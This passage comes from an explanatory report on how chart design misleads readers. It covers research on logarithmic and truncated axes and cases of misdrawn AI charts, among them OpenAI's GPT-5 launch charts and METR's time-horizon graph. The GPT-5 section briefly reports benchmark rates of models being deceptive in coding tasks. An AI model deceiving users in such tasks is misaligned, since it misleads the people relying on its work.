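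Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They explained logarithmic axes to 122 volunteers, then showed each of them five invented epidemics, each drawn in four ways. The graphs covered 20 days, and the volunteers predicted the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest-growing epidemic, predictions from logarithmic graphs were close to correct, while those from linear graphs were much too low. For the three fastest, predictions from linear graphs were clearly worse only when the axis extended to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, which squashed the curve against the bottom. A linear chart of AI progress that is tall enough for the newest model squashes older models in the same way.

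The explanation given beforehand is one likely reason for the difference between the two experiments, and the speed of growth is another. US deaths rose by 39% in the week that Romano and colleagues asked about, and over such a short period a straight line on a linear graph gives a reasonable forecast. Hutzler and colleagues' epidemics grew at least sevenfold in the ten days that people had to predict, so a straight line on a linear graph gives a forecast that is far too low. METR's recent rate of growth, about tenfold a year, makes a one-year forecast more like the task in Hutzler and colleagues' experiment.

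In one experiment, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023, *Is my visualization better than yours?*) asked people to describe graphs and predict how they would continue. People made more errors describing graphs with a logarithmic axis and more errors predicting from graphs with a linear one. A short lesson reduced both problems, especially for people with more mathematical education.

### From reading a graph to supporting a policy

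Whether an axis changes what people want done is a separate question from whether they can read it. *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) reports a series of experiments with American online workers. In one, 265 people saw graphs of coronavirus cases in four countries and rated each on seven-point scales. The table shows their average ratings alongside the results from Romano and colleagues.

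| Outcome | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the period with more deaths | 84% | 41% | Romano and colleagues |
| Same question, invented infection | 92% | 10% | Romano and colleagues |
| Accurate one-week prediction | 41% | 30% | Romano and colleagues |
| Speed of growth, out of 7 | 5.30 | 4.48 | Ryan and Evers |
| Danger, out of 7 | 5.85 | 5.67 | Ryan and Evers |
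| Need for strict policy, out of 7 | 5.42 | 5.16 | Ryan and Evers |

The axis had a large effect on how fast people thought cases were growing, but a much smaller effect on how dangerous they thought the virus was and what they thought governments should do. It made no significant difference to whether these participants planned to wear masks or keep their distance. In a larger experiment with 891 people, Ryan and Evers asked instead whether participants would do these things more or less than before, and the logarithmic group gave lower answers.

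They also showed half of another group a video of under two minutes about logarithmic axes before the group saw the graphs. The video reduced the effect on judgements of growth and danger but did not remove it.

The evidence that logarithmic axes make predictions less accurate is weaker. In two prediction experiments, with 266 and 403 people, Ryan and Evers found no significant difference between the axes in the tests they had registered in advance. A difference appeared only after they changed how they handled extreme answers. Again, most predictions were too low (77% in the first experiment and 72% in the second). When another group ranked three countries by growth rate, accuracy did not differ significantly between the axes.

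Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, found no effect on attitudes. They showed each of 2,500 Canadians a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. Support for the instruction to stay at home was practically the same in all three groups, as were expectations of when people would return to work. More than half the participants gave the highest possible level of support, which left little room for a graph to raise it. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen many such graphs.

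This result seems to contradict Romano and colleagues, who report that the axis changed policy preferences, but their own tables weaken that claim. When the two groups were compared directly, the axis had almost no effect on support for closing businesses, use of masks or support for a tax to pay for masks. The group shown the linear axis wanted businesses to stay closed only about two days longer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The differences became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well people understood the graph and how worried they were.

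The graph itself could have changed understanding and worry, so adjusting for them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. About 90% of the logarithmic group got the question about the invented infection wrong, compared with 8% of the linear group. Comparing only the people who got it wrong therefore sets nearly everyone in the logarithmic group against an unusual minority of the linear group. The unadjusted comparison is more trustworthy, and it agrees with the Canadian result.

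Ryan and Evers did find an effect on policy judgements, but their participants judged several countries from the graphs, including foreign ones they may have known little about. The Canadians were judging their own government's policy during a crisis. A graph probably has more influence when people have little other information.

### Data that span many powers of ten

Even readers who know that an axis is logarithmic tend to misread the space between its labels. *Lost in Magnitudes* (Batziakoudi, Rey and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people often treat that space as linear. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis is 316, but a linear reading gives 550. The error is larger on Our World in Data's chart of training compute, where each gridline marks 100 times as much compute as the one below. A system halfway between two gridlines used 10 times the amount marked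 by the lower one, but a linear reading gives about 50 times.

One family of designs splits each number into two parts, as scientific notation does:

v = m × 10^e.

A value can be written as m × 10^e, where e is the power of ten and m is a number from 1 up to 10. A chart can show e by a row, a colour or a section of the axis, and m by the height within it. Batziakoudi and colleagues generated many combinations of these, chose two and tested them online against linear bars, logarithmic bars and an earlier design of this type. The new designs performed at least as well as the others, made numerical comparisons easier and increased readers' confidence.

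These results come from bar charts that compare separate values, such as items in the French government's budget, and they may not apply to trends. If an axis gave each interval between powers of ten the same height but spaced the numbers within it evenly, steady exponential growth would look slow just after each power of ten and fast just before the next. The line would be ten times steeper just below 1,000 than just above 100. Such an axis would be worse than an ordinary logarithmic one for showing whether AI progress is speeding up.

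### Truncated axes

Most benchmark scores fit on a linear axis, and the usual complaint about graphs of them is that the axis doesn't start at zero. Pandey and colleagues showed in 2015 that people rate the difference between two bars as larger when the axis starts above zero.

Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, extended research on truncated axes to line charts. Forty people each rated the size or speed of the change in 48 charts on a five-point scale. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Many style guides are stricter about bars than lines, because a bar's length is supposed to be proportional to its value, but Correll and colleagues found no significant difference between the two chart types.

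Showing that the axis was incomplete did not reduce the exaggeration either. In a second experiment, 32 people saw ordinary truncated bars, bars with a visible break, and bars that faded out at the bottom. The exaggeration was about the same for all three. In a third, 25 people first had to write down the values of the first and last bars. Truncation did not make them overestimate the numerical change, but they still rated the change as more severe when the axis was truncated. The exaggeration therefore doesn't come only from people failing to read the labels.

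Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about warnings in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (2021). Across five studies, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers explained it, and doctoral students in quantitative subjects also showed it.

An axis need not always start at zero. Correll and colleagues reproduce a television graphic whose axis starts above zero, so that one bar is six times as tall as another although the tax rate it represents is only 1.13 times as high. They also reproduce a chart of global temperature that starts at 0 °F, which hides the change that matters by flattening a century of warming into an almost level line. They argue that no starting point is neutral, so designers have to decide how large a difference is meaningful and choose the axis accordingly.

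When an AI model's benchmark score rises from 90% to 95%, the number of mistakes halves, but a bar that starts at zero grows by less than 6%. Plotting the error rate from zero would show the halving without a truncated axis. Zero has no meaning on Epoch AI's capability index, so starting the axis there is no more honest than starting it at 100.

### Intervals and fitted lines

Error bars should make readers more cautious, but even scientists often misread them. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues asked published researchers to move two averages on a graph until the difference between them was just statistically significant. Many placed the two 95% intervals so that they just touched. If there were no real difference between two independent estimates with equal uncertainty, a gap at least that large would arise only about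 0.6% of the time, well below the usual threshold of 5%. If the bars show one standard error instead, as on the UK AI Security Institute's charts, the figure for bars that just touch is about 16%. Bars that just touch can therefore be strong or very weak evidence of a difference, depending on what the bars represent, which is usually stated in the caption.

Intervals can also make results look more predictable than they are. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Findings* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared intervals that showed the uncertainty in an average with intervals that showed how much individual outcomes varied. People who saw the first kind overestimated the benefit of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it. METR's intervals are of the first kind, because they describe uncertainty about a model's time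 horizon. A reader could take a narrow interval to mean that the model succeeds reliably on tasks of that length, when it would still fail about half of them.

Organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear of losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. The experiments mostly used numbers in text, so they are only indirect evidence about error bars.

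There is less evidence about fitted lines. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extend a clean curve better than scattered points, which suggests that drawing the fitted curve would help readers see where a trend leads. Their experiment did not test whether the line also makes readers too sure that the trend will continue. Overconfidence is the greater danger for AI charts, because an exponential and an S-curve can fit the same points.

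### What readers take away

Most of these experiments ask questions with a right answer. In *The main message is that sustainability would help* (Schuster, Koesten and colleagues, 2023), people instead described the main message of two climate charts in their own words. Six had no professional background in climate, communication or data visualisation, and 17 were experts.

The lay readers often used the chart's wording, or something close to it, and two quoted a title. They also listed particular years and temperatures, while the experts gave shorter and more general messages. For one chart, the median message was 73 words for lay readers and 29 for experts. The paper's title comes from a reader who looked at five scenarios for global temperature and concluded that "sustainability would help". Another reader repeated the chart's terms but said that fuel and sustainability had nothing to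 do with the rise in temperature, so repeating the wording did not prove that a reader understood the chart. Six people are too few to show how common this is.

Knoll, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *The Gulf of Interpretation*, studied a broader group of 42 readers aged 15 to 95, most with no experience of data visualisation. They compared the messages that readers took from eight published charts with those the designers had intended. Readers had particular trouble with unfamiliar terms and large amounts of data, and they struggled most with a stacked bar chart that its designer had classed as easy. Discussing the charts in small groups did not help readers find any further messages.

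These studies suggest that the title and labels of an AI chart deserve as much care as its axis. A reader who sees "the length of tasks AI can do" may repeat that phrase without mentioning the 50% chance of success. "Time horizon" is also the kind of unfamiliar term that caused problems in Knoll and colleagues' workshops.

### From epidemics and savings to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested what people conclude from a chart of AI progress. The findings about epidemics and savings apply to such charts to different degrees.

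Exponential growth bias probably carries over best, because it has appeared with invented series, money and disease, and with both numbers and graphs. But it is harder to identify in a real forecast than in an experiment, where the researchers invent the curve and know its right continuation. Someone who expects AI progress to slow down may be misjudging the curve or may have a good reason. Todd's forecasts were too low for both reasons.

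The errors people make in reading logarithmic and truncated axes should also occur with AI charts, since they depend more on a graph's shape than on its subject. AI charts may even be harder to read, because a time horizon combines human working time, a success rate and a fitted curve, and is less familiar than deaths or dollars.

Effects on attitudes are the least certain to carry over to AI charts. Canadians in April 2020 had seen weeks of graphs and felt the epidemic in their daily lives. Many people who see an AI chart have no comparable experience to judge it by, so the choice of axis could influence them more. It could also influence them less if they don't believe the quantity on the chart affects them.

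A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people METR's time horizons up to the end of 2025 on a randomly chosen type of axis and ask them to predict the horizon for September 2026. Some participants could also see task names on the axis or uncertainty intervals. The researchers could then ask whether a model with a two-hour horizon can do any two-hour task, and whether governments should do more about AI. Because GPT-6 Astra's result is already known, they could score the forecasts immediately, as long as they excluded people who had seen it.

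## Case reports of AI charts that were misdrawn or misread

When a published AI chart misleads people, it is usually because the data are false, the drawing doesn't match the data, the chart compares systems tested under different conditions, or readers misunderstand what quantity an accurate chart shows.

Individual cases show that such errors happen, but not how common they are. People mostly report mistakes that are easy to spot or that embarrass a famous company, while a chart with a doubtful baseline can mislead far more people without anyone noticing. It is also rarely possible to tell what effect an error had, because nobody recorded what viewers believed before they saw the chart.

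### An invented number

In the months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a picture spread on social media showing GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. The dot stood for 175 billion parameters and the circle for 100 trillion. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* explains that the picture was meant to suggest a huge leap in performance. One viral post with the same numbers said GPT-4 would make ChatGPT look like a toy.

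The figure for GPT-3 was correct. The one for GPT-4 apparently came from Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, who told Wired in 2021 that he had heard it from OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted it in a later question-and-answer session. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a writer who had helped to spread the number describes debunking it in April 2022, in an article with about 200,000 views, and again that November. The picture kept circulating. In January 2023 Altman called the number "complete bullshit", as Futurism reports, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the picture.

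Drawing a false number like this with circles makes it more striking. The claimed ratio was 571 to 1. If the circles' areas match that ratio, the large circle is about 24 times as wide as the small one. If a designer makes it 571 times as wide instead, its area is about 326,000 times as large.

Even a correct parameter count would not have shown how well the model performed. By the usual formula for training compute, GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would have been enough to train a model with 100 trillion parameters on only 35 billion tokens. That is less than an eighth of the tokens used to train GPT-3, so the model would have been badly undertrained.

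### Bars that did not match their numbers

During its GPT-5 launch livestream on 7 August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for the earlier model o3, which scored 69.1%, was the same height as the bar for 30.8% and shorter than the bar for 52.8%. Drawn to scale, it would have been more than twice as tall as the 30.8% bar and about 30% taller than the 52.8% bar.

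The error made GPT-5 look far ahead of o3, although its best score, 74.9%, was less than six points higher. The chart showed the correct numbers, but the experiments on truncated axes suggest that reading them does not fully correct the impression the bars give.

Another chart in the livestream showed how often the models were deceptive in coding tasks, so a lower figure was better. GPT-5 was labelled 50.0% and o3 47.4%, yet GPT-5 had the shorter bar. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that OpenAI's revised blog post gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. A bar for 16.5% should be about a third as tall as one for 47.4%, so the bar may have been roughly right and the label wrong. The 50.0% label made GPT-5 look worse to anyone who read it, which is some evidence that OpenAI was careless rather than dishonest.

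The coverage also contained errors. Somatirtha describes 50% as slightly better than 47.4%, but these are rates of deception, so lower is better. Futurism's *Off the Charts* accuses OpenAI of passing off a lower score, 52.8%, as an improvement on that of the previous model, o3. But 52.8% was GPT-5's score with reasoning switched off, and o3 always uses reasoning.

Altman quickly admitted to a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. The livestream recording still shows the original charts.

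### Models tested under different conditions

Correctly drawn bars can still mislead if the models were scored on different sets of problems. GPT-5's 74.9% came from 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI left out 23 that it had not validated on its own systems. Two days before GPT-5's launch, Anthropic had announced a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing problems and 76.1% if it had solved them all, so the published scores don't show which model was better. OpenAI disclosed the omission in a note, but comparison charts that reuse the score rarely include it.

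Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 is a clearer case, because it compared two models' scores from different test methods. Google announced a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 and 89.8% for human experts. Gemini Ultra wrote out 32 worked answers to each question, and a rule based mainly on majority vote picked the final one. GPT-4 answered once, after seeing five example questions. Google's technical report gave the results for both models under both methods.

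| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 worked answers, combined | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Google's 2023 announcement of Gemini Ultra showed it 3.6 points ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but the two scores came from different methods. When both models were tested the same way, Gemini Ultra was 2.7 points ahead if each answer was chosen using 32 sampled responses and 2.7 points behind if each model answered once. The announcement compared Gemini Ultra's higher score with GPT-4's lower one. The claim that Gemini Ultra had beaten human experts also depended on the method, since its single answers scored six points below theirs. Google labelled the methods in small print, so there was no false statement to correct.

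xAI did something similar in February 2025. Its chart for a competition maths test showed Grok 3's score when the most common of 64 answers counted, but gave only the single-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini. An OpenAI employee complained, and an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts in the past.

### The cost of a straight line

Generating 64 answers costs about 64 times as much as generating one. Companies often show the benefit of this extra computing by plotting scores against the amount of computing on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025) that these charts look like steady progress but show costs rising exponentially.

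A logarithmic vertical axis turns exponential growth in a result into a straight line, and a logarithmic horizontal axis does the same for exponential growth in the cost of getting that result. For example, if every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points to a model's score, plotting the score against spending on a logarithmic horizontal axis produces a straight line.

| Score | Cost per question | Cost of the latest 20 points |
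|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | |
| 40% | $10 | $9 |
| 60% | $100 | $90 |
| 80% | $1,000 | $900 |

On the logarithmic axis these scores form a straight line, and each step looks as easy as the one before. On a linear axis the line rises steeply at the left edge and is then almost flat.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. On a logarithmic axis, the two results are a little over two powers of ten apart. On a linear axis ten centimetres wide, the result that used less computing would be about half a millimetre from the left-hand edge. Ord also warns that a new model can seem better than an old one merely because its developer spent more on running it. To show real progress, a chart has to compare the two models at the same cost.

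The logarithmic axis still makes sense when costs span several powers of ten. High costs also may not last. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At those rates, a 172-fold difference in cost would disappear in nine months to two and a half years.

### "Twice as powerful" and a graph of nothing in particular

The World Economic Forum's 2024 article *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* said that the computational power of AI used to double roughly every 20 months, and that AI was now "getting twice as powerful every six months". Both figures match estimates of the doubling time of training compute. The first claim names roughly the right quantity, but most readers would take "twice as powerful" in the second to refer to ability.

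The mistake is easy to make because, for computers, "twice as powerful" technically means doing twice as many operations a second. But if readers take "powerful" to mean "capable", the sentence implies that AI becomes about a million times as capable in a decade, which no measure of capability could support.

Directly below this passage, the article shows Our World in Data's chart of test scores relative to human performance, with a caption about a rapid acceleration in capabilities. The chart's lines come from individual tests, many of which level off near the human score, and none of them doubles every six months. A reader could still easily take the chart as evidence for the six-month doubling. The sentence was still in the article in May 2025.

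In early August 2026, Elon Musk posted a bar graph with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars grew taller from July 2023 to July 2026, but the graph had no vertical axis and did not show what was being measured. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, traced it to a nearly identical graph from the investor Paul Graham, who had said it showed an unnamed company's revenue. Someone replying to Graham had apparently added an arrow labeled "it's so over", pointing to a time when the bars were still close to zero.

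Musk's chatbot, Grok, produced only guesses about whether the bars showed sales, users or internet searches. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, nevertheless responded that many of his friends and loved ones did not understand this yet. The shape alone seems to have been persuasive. Any quantity that keeps doubling looks like this on a linear axis, and one company's revenue can rise steeply because it is taking customers from rivals.

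### The reception of METR's graph

People have probably misread METR's time-horizon graph more often than any other AI chart. Its data and method are public, and METR has corrected the mistakes it found, so most of the problems have come from how people read it.

Nguyen and Fithian trace the best-known comparisons made with METR's graph. The New York Times, which had called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", likened the graph to Moore's law. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt likened it to the Keeling Curve, which showed that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere and gave governments a basis for planning. He thought METR's graph could do the same for AI risks.

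Comparing METR's trend to Moore's law is flattering, because Moore's law held for about half a century, while METR's trend starts with models from 2019. Steinhardt's comparison to the Keeling Curve is more defensible, since it concerns what a graph can be used for. But the Keeling Curve became influential partly because scientists have measured the same gas in the same unit since 1958, whereas METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its set of tasks.

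People with opposite aims used the graph. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it helped to prompt calls for slowing AI down, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. It can't have first persuaded Bengio, who signed an open letter calling for a pause two years before the graph existed. Nguyen and Fithian also presume that it convinced many people that investments in AI would pay off. Sequoia Capital used it to make that case in January 2026, when the firm extended the seven-month doubling until AI could do tasks that take a human expert a century, which it expected in 2037.

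Later that month, METR (2026) published a note on the graph's limitations by Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main authors, who called it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of even months or years. METR had itself encouraged some extrapolation by projecting in its original paper that AI would reach a horizon of one working month in 2030. Kwa still stands by that projection but thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half.

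### Hours of whose work?

A time horizon measures a person's working time, but it can be misread as how long an AI system can work on its own. This is the first misunderstanding in Kwa's note and the first that METR corrects on its web page. The mistake is understandable because the unit is hours, the models do work without help during the test, and "time horizon" sounds like a limit on how long something can continue.

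An agent's running time can be shorter or longer than the time a person would need for the same task. An agent that works five times as fast as a person will finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve in many decades. Calling that an 88-hour time horizon would greatly understate the problem's difficulty.

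Another common error was to leave out what kind of task had been measured. Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts made claims about tasks in general, though METR's paper had not. None of the posts Marcus had seen considered that a result about software might not apply elsewhere. METR's later work partly supported the posts. It found that horizons in several other fields were growing in a similar way, but some were far shorter, so the posts were more wrong about what AI could do than about how fast it was improving.

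In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that another graph in METR's paper would have had much less impact than the famous one. In that graph, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

Critics can misread the graph too. Naam titled an article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* because tasks inside OpenAI and Google gave much shorter horizons. But Naam acknowledges in the article that METR measures performance on a benchmark. A gap between benchmark tasks and office work shows that people were wrong to apply the graph to office work, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements were wrong.

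### Whether the caveats survive

*This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (MIT Technology Review, 5 February 2026) discussed these problems. Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". Kwa expected the hype machine to strip out the caveats whatever METR did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the article "particularly nuanced".

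The day after it appeared, METR published a new page for the graph. The page now has questions and answers, several of which correct specific misreadings, such as the belief that an eight-hour time horizon means AI can automate all jobs.

Later events mostly support Kwa's pessimism. AInauten's news summary *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, which complains that nobody reads the footnotes, wrongly describes METR's graph as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve.

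More careful writers also leave out details. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. But Thompson writes in the introduction that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours, without mentioning that this figure is for a 50% chance of success. Two weeks earlier, METR had lowered the figure to about 12 hours.

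MIT Technology Review covered the subject again in November, when METR released its update with longer tasks. The magazine blamed the earlier misinterpretations on the complexity of METR's measures. Newsroom America wrote in a summary of the article that the original graph had shown a doubling every four months, but METR's headline figure had been about seven months. Over 18 months, doubling every four months gives 23-fold growth, compared with 6-fold for doubling every seven.

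This time, METR's Kinniment and colleagues used the title to warn that capabilities were improving rapidly but "getting harder to measure". One news headline about the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, left out the success rate and the kind of work. But Newsroom America reported in its headline that AI's gains continued on verifiable tasks and lagged on judgement, which is one of the most important qualifications to the graph. This qualification may have reached the headline because METR had tested models on tasks that require judgement and could report it as a finding. The 50% success rate is much easier to leave out because it is part of the definition of a time horizon.
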